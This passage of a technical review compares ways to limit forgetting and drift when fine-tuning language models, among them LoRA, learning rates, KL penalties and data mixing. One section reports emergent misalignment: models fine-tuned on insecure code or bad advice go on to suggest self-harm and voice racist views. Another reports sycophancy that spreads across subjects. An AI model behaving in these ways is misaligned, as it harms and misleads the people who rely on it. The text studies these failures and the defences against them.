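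The method also needs memory to store a pretrained value and a Fisher value for every weight. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 32 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. Estimating the Fisher values also requires general text, which could be mixed into the fine-tuning data instead. The method would be more useful if developers who keep their pretraining data private published the Fisher values.

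Distance was also a poor indicator of forgetting in real fine-tuning runs. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. They tracked the sum of the absolute weight changes, the straight-line distance from the starting weights and the largest single change. None of these measures noticeably separated the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the rest. However, the experiment tested distance as a warning sign, not as a penalty, which would also change the direction in which the weights move.

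### Weight decay in practice

Kotha and Liang tuned weight decay in their 150-million-parameter models and found a small, noisy effect on the target loss. They settled on 0.1, at the upper end of the usual range. They also cite work by Kim and colleagues in which, when data was scarce, weight decay helped pretraining but not continued pretraining. When Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama on web navigation without general data, tuning weight decay improved accuracy by less than 2%, compared with up to 4.5% from mixing in instruction data.

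These results are surprising because ridge regularisation, the textbook counterpart of weight decay, easily beat replay in Kotha and Liang's regression model. They conclude that fine-tuning needs a different kind of regularisation. The discrepancy may arise partly because their ridge penalty pulled towards the pretrained vector, whereas weight decay pulls towards zero. With 390 target points, the same large-sample formulas as before give an error of about 27 for the best ridge penalty towards zero, compared with 22 for replay and 6 for the penalty towards the pretrained vector.

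The distance penalty is therefore the closer counterpart, but they did not test it on language models. In their regression, every coefficient is equally important to the predictions, so distance in the weights measures prediction error exactly. This is not true of a language model, so the penalty might work less well there.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on whether weight decay reduces forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on programming instructions with two strengths of weight decay, and the model learned and forgot about as much as it did without weight decay. After 8 and 16 passes over the data, the models with weight decay got worse generally. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't reduce forgetting either.

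### What a low rank limits

The low-rank matrix that LoRA adds to a frozen weight matrix $W$ is the product of two thin ones:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB.$$

$A$ has $r$ columns and as many rows as $W$, and $B$ has $r$ rows and as many columns as $W$. The rank $r$ is usually between 8 and 64, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. One matrix starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. For a $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which saves a lot of memory.

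For an input $x$, LoRA changes the layer's output by $\frac{\alpha}{r}A(Bx)$. Since $Bx$ has only $r$ numbers, the update can respond to only $r$ features of the input and change the output in only $r$ directions. But LoRA doesn't limit the size of the change, and training sets these features and directions to lower the target loss. If nearly every request contains one of the features, even a rank-one update can change the response to nearly every request. This fits the earlier finding that many LoRA fine-tunes weakened refusals.

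Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its weight changes over many more directions than LoRA does. Biderman and colleagues found that, even early in training, it takes 10 to 100 times LoRA's usual rank to account for 90% of the variation in those changes. They note that this does not prove the task needs so many directions, since a good low-rank solution may exist that ordinary training does not find.

### Does LoRA forget less?

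Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, on code and mathematics. They trained on both ordinary text (up to 20 billion tokens) and instructions (up to 16 passes over about 100,000 programming examples or 395,000 mathematics examples). They tested code with HumanEval and mathematics with GSM8K. The general score is the average of three tests of common sense and science, taken late in training. LoRA had a rank of 256 except where noted.

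| Target data | Best target score, full / LoRA | General score, full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 26.3 / 22.4 | 54.5 / 61.7 |
| Programming instructions | 49.7 / 49.8 | 41.4 / 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Mathematical web text | 29.3 / 20.3 | 61.3 / 61.6 |
| Mathematics instructions | 64.2 / 63.4 | 55.9 / 56.7 |

LoRA preserved general abilities well when models were fine-tuned on code, but hardly at all when they were fine-tuned on mathematics. Models trained with lower ranks learned less and forgot less, so rank partly controls how far the model adapts. At the same target score, LoRA tended to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning on code, but more on mathematics.

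Marek and colleagues found the opposite of the paper's title: LoRA learned less and forgot more. They fine-tuned a much smaller model on mathematical text. The three main comparisons chose their learning rates differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement:

| Comparison | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marek and colleagues | The same low rate for both methods | LoRA learned less and forgot more |
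| Biderman and colleagues | The best rate for the target task, chosen separately for each method | LoRA usually learned less and forgot less |
| Liu and colleagues | Every rate in a sweep, with checkpoints from during training | Full fine-tuning did better on both |

Biderman and colleagues report that LoRA's best learning rate is typically between 0.00005 and 0.0005, about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The shared rate of 0.00001 in the first comparison was therefore probably too low for LoRA, which would explain why it learned less. Why it forgot more is harder to explain. Training continued until the held-out loss began to rise, so LoRA may have forgotten more because it trained for many more steps, but this is a guess. The comparison also shows only one run of each method.

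When Liu and colleagues kept only the learning rate that was best for the target task, they reproduced the result that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. But lowering the learning rate of full fine-tuning also makes it learn less and forget less. Once they included the runs with lower rates, they found, for every LoRA checkpoint, a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off than lower ones.

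The GPT-2 small experiments covered mathematics, code and general instructions, but the Llama-2-7B experiments covered only mathematics, where full fine-tuning already had the advantage over LoRA in the earlier work. LoRA may therefore still be better for code in larger models. The result also holds only when full fine-tuning uses the same optimiser as pretraining. A model pretrained with AdamW forgot more when fine-tuned with Muon, a newer optimiser, and a model pretrained with Muon forgot more when fine-tuned with AdamW.

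*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) gives some evidence that the low rank itself can reduce forgetting. Among models that fitted the target data equally well, those trained with LoRA forgot less. But LoRA can also add strong directions to a weight matrix that are unlike any in the pretrained matrix. The paper calls these "intruder dimensions". They cause forgetting and build up as a model learns one task after another, until it forgets more than it would with full fine-tuning.

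An experiment with BERT, an older and smaller language model, found no such reversal. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on several tasks in turn caused 19.9 points of forgetting with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5%, so LoRA must have learned the tasks much less well to begin with.

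The method used to teach a model something new also affects how much of it survives later fine-tuning. In *Learning to Remember*, a thesis on the early-exposure experiments described above, Feng (2026) trained 135-million-parameter models on text about music and then on chemistry or instructions. For a given loss on the later task, models that had learned about music through full fine-tuning generally kept more of that knowledge than models that had learned it through rank-64 LoRA.

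LoRA is a good way to save memory, and it often reduces forgetting at its usual settings. Someone who has the hardware for full fine-tuning should try a lower learning rate before choosing LoRA to limit drift.

### Lower learning rates and earlier stopping

A smaller weight change can keep most of the improvement on the target with much less forgetting. Suppose that training moves the weights in a straight line from their pretrained values to the point where the target loss is lowest, and that the target loss and the loss on general data are both quadratic along that line. After a fraction $a$ of the distance, the model has made $1-(1-a)^2$ of the total improvement on the target, and $a^2$ of the total forgetting has occurred. Halfway along, it has 75% of the improvement and 25% of the forgetting. The last tenth of the distance adds 1% of the improvement and 19% of the forgetting.

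Real training doesn't follow a straight line, but Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which small gains on the target task came with larger losses in general ability. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the target score by 1.0 points but kept the score on a set of general and safety tests 9.3 points higher. On chemistry questions, the settings with the best target score beat a balanced choice by 2.2 points on the target but lost another 7.1 points of general ability. The pattern also appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model.

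A low learning rate was not enough for every task. On questions from the American bar exam, the balanced setting raised accuracy by 23.3 points but reduced general ability by 9.9 points. Limiting the drop in general ability to two points reduced the gain to 7.3 points. Mixing in general data would be most useful in a case like this, but the experiments did not include it.

To find good settings in fewer runs, Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate on a list. If general ability falls by more than two points, they next try the middle of the lower rates. Otherwise, they try the middle of the higher ones, and they repeat this until no rates remain. They then test whether a larger batch does better. This method took four runs instead of 21 and found the best settings on two of the three tasks.

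Lowering the learning rate helps only up to a point. In the small models that Marek and colleagues trained, each reduction helped less than the one before, and eventually further reductions only made training take longer.

Stopping early is less reliable. Forgetting tends to grow with training time, as Biderman and colleagues found, but much of it can happen before the target score peaks. Joshi and colleagues saw catastrophic forgetting begin early in training and concluded that fewer passes over the data would not prevent it. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes a model trained with LoRA on competition mathematics. Its target score peaked around the twelfth pass, when it had already lost about 5.5 points to forgetting.

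Early stopping may protect a model's internal knowledge better than its behaviour. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes small models pretrained on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned on sequences that left out some of its rules. The models quickly stopped using those rules, but their internal representations deteriorated only after much longer training. This fits the earlier evidence that models which stop refusing can still recognise harmful requests.

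### Flatter minima and averaged weights

Some methods look for weights where small changes do little harm. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* trains the model to have a low loss even after the worst small change to its weights:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon).$$

At each step, the method moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This requires two gradients per step, so training takes about twice the compute.

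Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, tested the method by taking a Llama-2-7B model already tuned on Alpaca and fine-tuning it further on Open-Platypus, a set of reasoning problems. They also tried rehearsal (replay of earlier data) and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Before this second round of training, the model averaged 51.9 on general tests.

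| Other restraint | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 52.2 |
| Rehearsal | 48.1 | 51.1 |
| Weight averaging | 51.0 | 52.0 |

To equalise the compute, the researchers gave ordinary training two passes over the data and sharpness-aware training one. The ordinary run thus had twice as many updates in which to forget, so the comparison with no other restraint may exaggerate the benefit of sharpness-aware training. It is also unclear why the method works so well, since it flattens the loss on the target data, whereas forgetting depends on the curvature of the general loss.

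Weight averaging takes much less compute because it requires no extra training, and one can try several averages after a single run. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally moves the model back to the midpoint between them, so the calculation for stopping halfway along a straight line applies here too.

### Combining these restraints with mixing

Many mixing experiments already include other methods of limiting drift. Marek and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.02 in most of their runs, and Kotha and Liang used 0.1 in their small models, so replay helped even with weight decay already applied. Drayson combined replay with LoRA and a low learning rate in the Welsh and terminal training. Zhao and colleagues also used low-rank updates in their medical runs with replay.

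LoRA combines easily with mixing because LoRA changes which weights are trained, while mixing changes the data. However, LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate, so a mixing fraction that worked for full fine-tuning may not suit it. The sweep described earlier should be repeated after switching methods.

A lower learning rate and mixing in general data partly substitute for each other, as the fast replay runs by Marek and colleagues showed. If training time matters little, a low learning rate with a small share of general data is a cautious starting point.

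Combining restraints does not always help. Li and colleagues describe sharpness-aware training as complementary to rehearsal, and adding it to rehearsal raised the score from 48.1 to 51.1. But sharpness-aware training scored 52.2 without rehearsal, so adding rehearsal to it brought no benefit on those tests.

In Feng's 135-million-parameter models, using dropout while teaching a new skill helped that skill survive later training and protected general text prediction, as mixing in 1% general text did. In a billion-parameter model, dropout still helped the skill survive but worsened general text prediction, possibly because the dropout rate was poorly tuned.

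## KL penalties compared with mixing

A KL penalty limits changes in a model's predictions rather than in its weights, and its effect depends on the text used to compute it. A penalty computed on general data preserves the model's other behaviour, much as mixing does, while one computed on the target data limits the change that fine-tuning is meant to make. Papers call both methods a KL penalty, which explains part of their disagreement over whether KL penalties or mixing works better.

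### The same penalty on target data and on general data

Let $h$ be a context, meaning a prompt and the part of the answer written so far. As before, $\pi$ is the reference model's distribution over the next token and $p$ that of the model in training. A KL penalty on the target data gives the loss

$$L_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \text{target}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,h)\,\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,h)\big),$$

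and a KL penalty on general data gives

$$L_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \text{general}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,h)\,\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,h)\big).$$

The formulas differ only in where the contexts come from, but they favour different models. Take one target context, and let $q$ be the distribution of the next token in the target data. Leaving out constants, the target loss there is $-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)$ and the penalty on the target data is $-\lambda\sum_v \pi(v)\log p(v)$. Their sum is lowest at

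$$p^* = \frac{q + \lambda\pi}{1+\lambda}.$$

A KL penalty on the target data therefore blends each target answer with the reference model's old answer. Suppose the task is arithmetic in which the plus sign means multiplication, so "4 + 2" should give 8. The reference model gives 8 a probability of 1% and 6 a probability of 99%. The probability of 8 that minimizes the total loss is then 0.91 with $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.51 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.10 with $\lambda = 10$.

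A KL penalty on general data is a form of mixing with softer labels. At each position in the general text, the model learns to match the reference model's whole distribution instead of the single token that comes next. The best probability for the target answer, 8, remains 1 however heavily the penalty is weighted. The penalty conflicts with the target loss only because the model uses the same parameters to make predictions in both kinds of context.

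Some papers use the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the new model's predictions. The two directions give nearly equal values while the models are close.

### Emergent misalignment

The most detailed comparisons of KL penalties and mixing concern *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained models to answer programming requests with code that had hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, they suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday question and expressed racist and sexist views.

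*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the ordinary weakening of refusals described in the first section. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and after training only a single rank-one update. Data that doesn't look dangerous has also caused it, including number sequences with "evil" associations and unpopular tastes in art.

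The cause is still in dispute. Kaczér and colleagues cite an explanation by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that a model learns to be harmful in general more easily than in one subject alone. Being harmful in general takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. Changing the learning schedule doesn't seem to prevent this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss.

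### Defences compared on four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 32-billion-parameter version, on the four harmful datasets described earlier (insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice). Each run used LoRA and made one pass over 5,400 examples. They asked each fine-tuned model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

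They also asked held-out questions from the training domain. A high rate of harmful answers to these questions was a good result, because it showed that the model could still learn from the training data despite the defence.

The researchers applied the KL penalty on the harmful target data, with a weight of 0.1. For mixing, they added 5% general data from WildGuardMix, a varied set of harmless requests with mostly synthetic answers. They used three versions of this data: examples drawn at random, examples chosen by perplexity gap with refusals removed, and random requests answered by the original model.

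There were three other defences. LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal states. Persona-vector steering adds a direction associated with evil behaviour to those states during training, so that training moves the weights less toward that behaviour. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant.

The table gives results for the smaller model. Each cell shows the percentage of misaligned answers, first to general questions (lower is better) and then to questions in the training domain (higher is better). The last column instead shows the percentage of incoherent answers to general questions, averaged over the four datasets.

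| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty on target data | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 |
| Random mixing | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 | 18.5 |
| Selected mixing | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 | 13.4 |
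| Mixing with the model's own answers | 0.8 / 54.1 | 2.5 / 23.4 | 4.5 / 54.0 | 1.6 / 17.3 | 12.9 |
| Persona vector | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9 / 53.2 | 16.5 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 52.5 | 17.9 / 14.7 | 14.0 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 | 17.8 |

On legal data, the KL penalty removed 91% of the broad misalignment but also 62% of what the model would have learned in the domain. Selected mixing removed 97% of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the learning. Results were similar on the other three datasets, and even random mixing hardly reduced learning.

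The KL penalty preserved coherence much better than random mixing. With the penalty, only about 1% of general answers were incoherent, the same as before fine-tuning. Random mixing did not reduce incoherence on average, and adding more data could increase it. On legal data, incoherence rose from 20% with 5% added data to 33% with 20%. Incoherent answers cannot count as misaligned, so incoherence also affects the measured rate of misalignment. On security data, random mixing reduced misaligned answers to 1.4%, but 26% of answers were incoherent, up from 19% without any defence. Some of that reduction may have come from misaligned answers becoming too incoherent to count.

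A weaker penalty might have left more room for learning, so Kaczér and colleagues tried several weights:

| KL weight $\lambda$ | Legal | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 4.0 / 51.6 |
| 0.01 | 23.5 / 22.1 | 1.1 / 52.5 |
| 0.03 | 18.4 / 19.6 | 0.5 / 50.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 0.4 / 25.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 5.7 |

On code, a KL penalty weight of 0.03 removed 87% of the broad misalignment and barely reduced learning. On legal data, no weight both limited misalignment and preserved learning. The main comparison therefore understates how well the penalty can work on code, but the choice of weight doesn't explain its problem on legal data.

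In the 32-billion-parameter model, the KL penalty left less broad misalignment than selected mixing on three of the four datasets. On medical advice, the rate was 35.4% without a defence, 2.5% with the penalty and 7.9% with selected mixing. The penalty again reduced learning in the domain, from 64.3% to 37.7%, while mixing reduced it only to 59.2%. Raising the share of selected data from 5% to 50% reduced broad misalignment on medical advice to 0.4% and still had little effect on learning.

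Every number in these tables comes from a single training run. The two results for the KL penalty on legal data at a weight of 0.1 (2.2% and 3.0%) differ by 0.8 points, so smaller gaps between methods are weak evidence of a real difference. Scores can also shift with the judge, though the ranking of methods held when Kaczér and colleagues rescored some answers with GPT-4o. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the usual measure of misalignment changes substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that it does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

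The length of the added answers could also distort results for mixing. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once. Most of this effect came from a difference in response length between the two kinds of data. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

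### When the target task contradicts the model

A defence used on every customer's data must not stop a model from learning harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems in which the symbols had new meanings, as in the example above. Accuracy after standard fine-tuning was 30% when only plus and times were swapped, and 34% to 38% in two harder versions. Selected mixing gave similar or higher accuracy. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at its pre-training level of 0% or 1% in all three versions. On ordinary arithmetic, however, the penalty gave the highest accuracy of any method (48%, compared with 37% for standard fine-tuning).

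Such a complete failure is surprising because, by the formula for $p^*$, a weight of 0.1 should still allow the new answer a probability of about 0.9. The code may average the target loss over the tokens in an example but sum the penalty. A weight of 0.1 would then act like 10 on an example with 100 tokens, and the best probability for the new answer would be only about 0.1. This is a guess, but it is a good reason to check how the code averages each term before copying a penalty weight from a paper.

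With the same KL penalty, the model still learned to answer questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. It scored 0% before training, 41.6% after standard fine-tuning, 44.6% with the penalty and 40.3% with selected mixing. The penalty's advantage comes from one run, and the researchers left the penalty out when they repeated the test with five random seeds. But five runs of standard fine-tuning varied by only about 0.7 points, so the gain is probably not just chance.

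The new arithmetic conflicts more with the model's existing predictions than the Faroese task does. Faroese answers are phrases the model can copy from the passage, while the new arithmetic contradicts answers to which the model gave high probability. Under $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, the penalty for raising a token's probability to 1 is $-\log \pi$ of that token, which is 4.6 if the reference model gave it a probability of 1%, but only 1.6 if it gave it 20%.

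Target tokens that contradict a model's confident predictions may cause much of the forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that forgetting nearly disappeared on its benchmarks when training ignored these tokens. If they do cause much of the forgetting, a KL penalty on the target data prevents the most drift on the same tasks where it most hinders learning.

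A small reinforcement-learning test gave a similar result. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 school mathematics problems with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. Over three runs, average accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a KL penalty. It reached 88%, 78% and 61% with KL weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1. When training alternated with batches of general data, at shares of 5% and 20%, accuracy reached 91% to 94%. The test measured only mathematics, so it does not show whether either method prevented misalignment.

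### A benchmark that favoured the KL penalty

Another benchmark, which compared seven methods, reached the opposite ranking. It used Qwen3-8B, with harmful medical advice as target data and about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as general data. The aim was again for the model to learn the medical behaviour but stay aligned elsewhere.

Adding the 300 examples to the training data did not prevent broad misalignment, and giving them enough weight to prevent it made the model worse at the target task. A KL penalty on the same 300 examples gave a better trade-off between preventing misalignment and learning the task than either approach. It also did better than more elaborate methods, such as removing the part of each target update that pointed along the gradient of the alignment data. Longer training with the penalty improved the trade-off further.

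In a harmless-looking task from the same benchmark, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and the model confirmed it. The model became better at mathematics but more sycophantic, agreeing with false claims even on questions it could answer correctly. The sycophancy spread to questions about capital cities and medicine.

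The general data consisted of examples in which the assistant corrected false claims about capital cities. These did not stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers about divisors; only examples about divisors did. The results varied widely between runs, so they are weak evidence about which method is best, but they suggest that a narrow set of general examples mainly protects subjects close to it.

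### Explaining the disagreement

The two benchmarks applied their KL penalties to different data. Kaczér and colleagues applied theirs to the harmful target data, where it opposed learning, while the other group applied theirs to alignment data. This explains why the penalty interfered with the task much more in the first benchmark than in the second, but not why mixing worked so well in one and so badly in the other.

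The best-controlled test of where to apply the KL penalty concerns ordinary forgetting. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught three chat models of about 4 billion parameters new facts from biomedical or engineering documents, using 9,600 short-answer questions per run. They applied the same KL penalty, with a weight of 0.25, to different texts, and also tried next-token training on two sets of answers. "Facts gained" is the rise in correct answers about the documents, and "general loss" is the average decline on five general benchmarks, both in points.

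| General data and loss | Facts gained | General loss | Change on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 28.1 | −44.9 |
| KL penalty on the target answers | 14.0 | 20.6 | −43.3 |
| KL penalty on the model's unprompted text | 15.6 | 9.2 | −14.2 |
| Next-token loss on a dataset's answers to general requests | 15.7 | 7.5 | −7.4 |
| Next-token loss on the model's own answers to those requests | 15.0 | 3.1 | −4.0 |
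| KL penalty on the model's own answers | 15.5 | 2.4 | −2.6 |

Most of the damage came from the models learning to answer too briefly. Their typical response to an instruction in IFEval shrank from 190 words to 20, and one model replied to a request for a letter with a single sentence. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, because that test only compared the probabilities of the answer options. A KL penalty computed on short target answers can do little to prevent overly brief responses, because a penalty weight of 0.25 still lets the model stop with a probability of at least 0.8 where a target answer ends.

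The comparison is slightly unfair to the target-data penalty, which covered about a tenth as many tokens as the others. The penalty on unprompted text covered as many tokens as the penalty on the model's own answers but still allowed almost four times the general loss. Unprompted text may therefore protect other abilities less well than it protected knowledge in the experiments by Marek and colleagues. Shi and colleagues did not test safety.

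A penalty on target data can work very well in other settings. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 chat models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text and composing headlines. Each run used LoRA and 1,000 examples, and they repeated every setting with seven random seeds. For general data, they added passages from an open web corpus and trained on them with the next-token loss. Each cell shows the average drop on six general benchmarks, then the gain on the target task, both in points.

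| KL weight on target data | No general data | One web passage per target example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 / 2.5 | 5.4 / 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 2.8 / 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 / 1.8 | −0.1 / 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.7 | −0.2 / 0.4 |

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed 92% of the forgetting but also more than a quarter of the improvement on the task. Mixing alone removed about two thirds of the forgetting and kept almost all of the task improvement. A very weak penalty combined with some web text worked best for keeping the full improvement. Tripling the web text at that penalty weight reduced the loss in general performance from 2.8 to 2.0 points, and adding still more did not help further.

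This is hard to reconcile with the previous table, where a weight 25 times as large prevented only a quarter of the forgetting. The penalty may work better on writing tasks because the models could already do them fairly well. Differences in averaging could also be responsible, as in the altered arithmetic, because Shi and colleagues average both the loss and the penalty over each answer's tokens. Either way, each new training setup needs its own sweep of penalty weights.

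The 300 alignment examples came from a dataset of paired answers, not from the model itself. The preferred answer in a pair is sometimes better than the alternative without being good. Mixing trains the model to give the preferred answers, while the KL penalty uses them only as contexts. This probably explains part of the penalty's advantage. In the table of results from Shi and colleagues, switching from the dataset's answers to the model's own cut general loss by more than half under the same next-token loss.

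But in the other benchmark, Kaczér and colleagues found nearly the same rates of emergent misalignment with 5% added data, whether the answers came from the dataset or the model. On medical advice, for instance, the rates were 4.4% and 4.5% in the smaller model, and 11.3% and 11.4% in the larger one. Using the model's own answers mainly improved coherence. In the larger model, an average of 1.8% of responses were incoherent when the added answers were its own, compared with 7.4% when they came from the dataset.

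The number of examples cannot explain the disagreement, because 5% of 5,400 is only 270. Their variety is a more plausible explanation. WildGuardMix covers many kinds of request, and in the benchmark that favoured the KL penalty, mixing worked better with a more diverse set of safety examples.

Mixing in randomly chosen examples removed most of the misalignment in the smaller model. Choosing examples by perplexity gap improved on random choice by 0.1 to 2.9 points, so selection cannot explain why mixing worked either.

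The two benchmarks define success differently. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment. The other group counted an answer as aligned only if it scored at least 80, because the original model never scored lower. A defence such as mixing that raised scores from 20 to 60 would therefore look effective by the first threshold and inadequate by the second. Applying both thresholds to both sets of answers would show how much this difference matters.

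Neither benchmark tested a KL penalty on a broad, carefully selected set of general examples. Given the results on forgetting, this is the obvious next experiment, since NADS does roughly the same thing.

### When the restraint ends

A KL penalty may not protect a model that is later fine-tuned without one. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found the penalty suppressed emergent misalignment while it was applied, but a small amount of further training without it was enough for the harmful behaviour to spread.

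This fits Soligo and colleagues' explanation. If general harmfulness is the easier and more stable solution, the penalty holds the model at a narrow solution that the target loss alone would not favour. Once the penalty is removed, more training on the same data moves the model towards the general solution. Mixing might have the same weakness, because it also changes the objective only while it is in use, but Kaczér and colleagues did not test this. Until someone tests it, it is safest to keep the general data or the penalty in every later round.

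### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that KL divergence on the target data predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere, which is an argument for penalising it even though the penalty hinders learning. In their main experiment, they first trained a small network to recognise pictures of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. For an even digit, any even number counted as correct. They then trained the network further on the digits alone, by supervised or reinforcement learning, and measured what it forgot about clothing.

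All the runs fell on a single curve relating forgetting to the KL divergence from the original network, measured on digits. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In language models, the divergence explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same accuracy, and they attribute this to a smaller KL divergence from the original model. Suppose any even digit is a correct answer to an image of a 4, and the original model gives probabilities of 0.3 to "2", 0.1 to "4" and 0.6 to odd numbers. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and reinforces the correct ones, which tends towards 0.75 for "2" and 0.25 for "4", a divergence of $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.9$ from the original distribution. Supervised fine-tuning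 with "4" as the only label would produce a divergence of $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$ for the same accuracy. When the researchers chose the supervised labels to minimise the divergence, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

The relationship is weaker in other experiments. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. For example, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks at a divergence of 39, but only 28.9 at a divergence of 48. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six results for each combination of model and task. Divergence on the target data is therefore a useful warning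 sign but cannot replace tests of general ability. A correlation also does not mean that penalising the divergence will prevent forgetting, as the results of the penalty on short factual answers showed.

In reinforcement learning, an explicit KL penalty may not be needed to limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained models with and without one and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. The protection seems to come from training on answers that the current model writes. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* presents a theory in which replay has a smaller role in KL-regularised reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. In the reinforcement learning case, replay leaves the ideal solution unchanged and helps only with a problem caused by finite batches.

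Supervised fine-tuning can gain much of the same protection if the target answers come from a recent version of the model. At the start of each pass, Chen and colleagues had the model answer the target prompts again, then trained it on the correct answers. Target accuracy was at least as high as with training on a larger model's answers, and there was little or no forgetting. Training on answers written once by the original model, however, still caused severe forgetting. The method only works for tasks whose answers a program can check, which rules out most writing and much professional advice.

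## Checking that drift was limited

None of the methods so far prevents every kind of drift, so anyone who fine-tunes a model should compare the result with the reference model. The comparison takes far less compute than training, but a badly chosen test can make a damaged model look fine.

### A test plan

Checking for drift starts with testing the reference model, using the same prompts, chat template and sampling settings as for the fine-tuned model. Published benchmark scores are a poor substitute because they may come from different prompts and scoring scripts. The next step is to test the fine-tuned model and the $p = 0$ run from the sweep. Without that run, a small amount of drift could mean either that mixing worked or that there was little drift to prevent.

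| What to measure | Test data | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Target performance | Held-out target examples | Score of each model |
| General loss | Unused text from the source of the general data, and text from a different source | Rise in loss on each passage |
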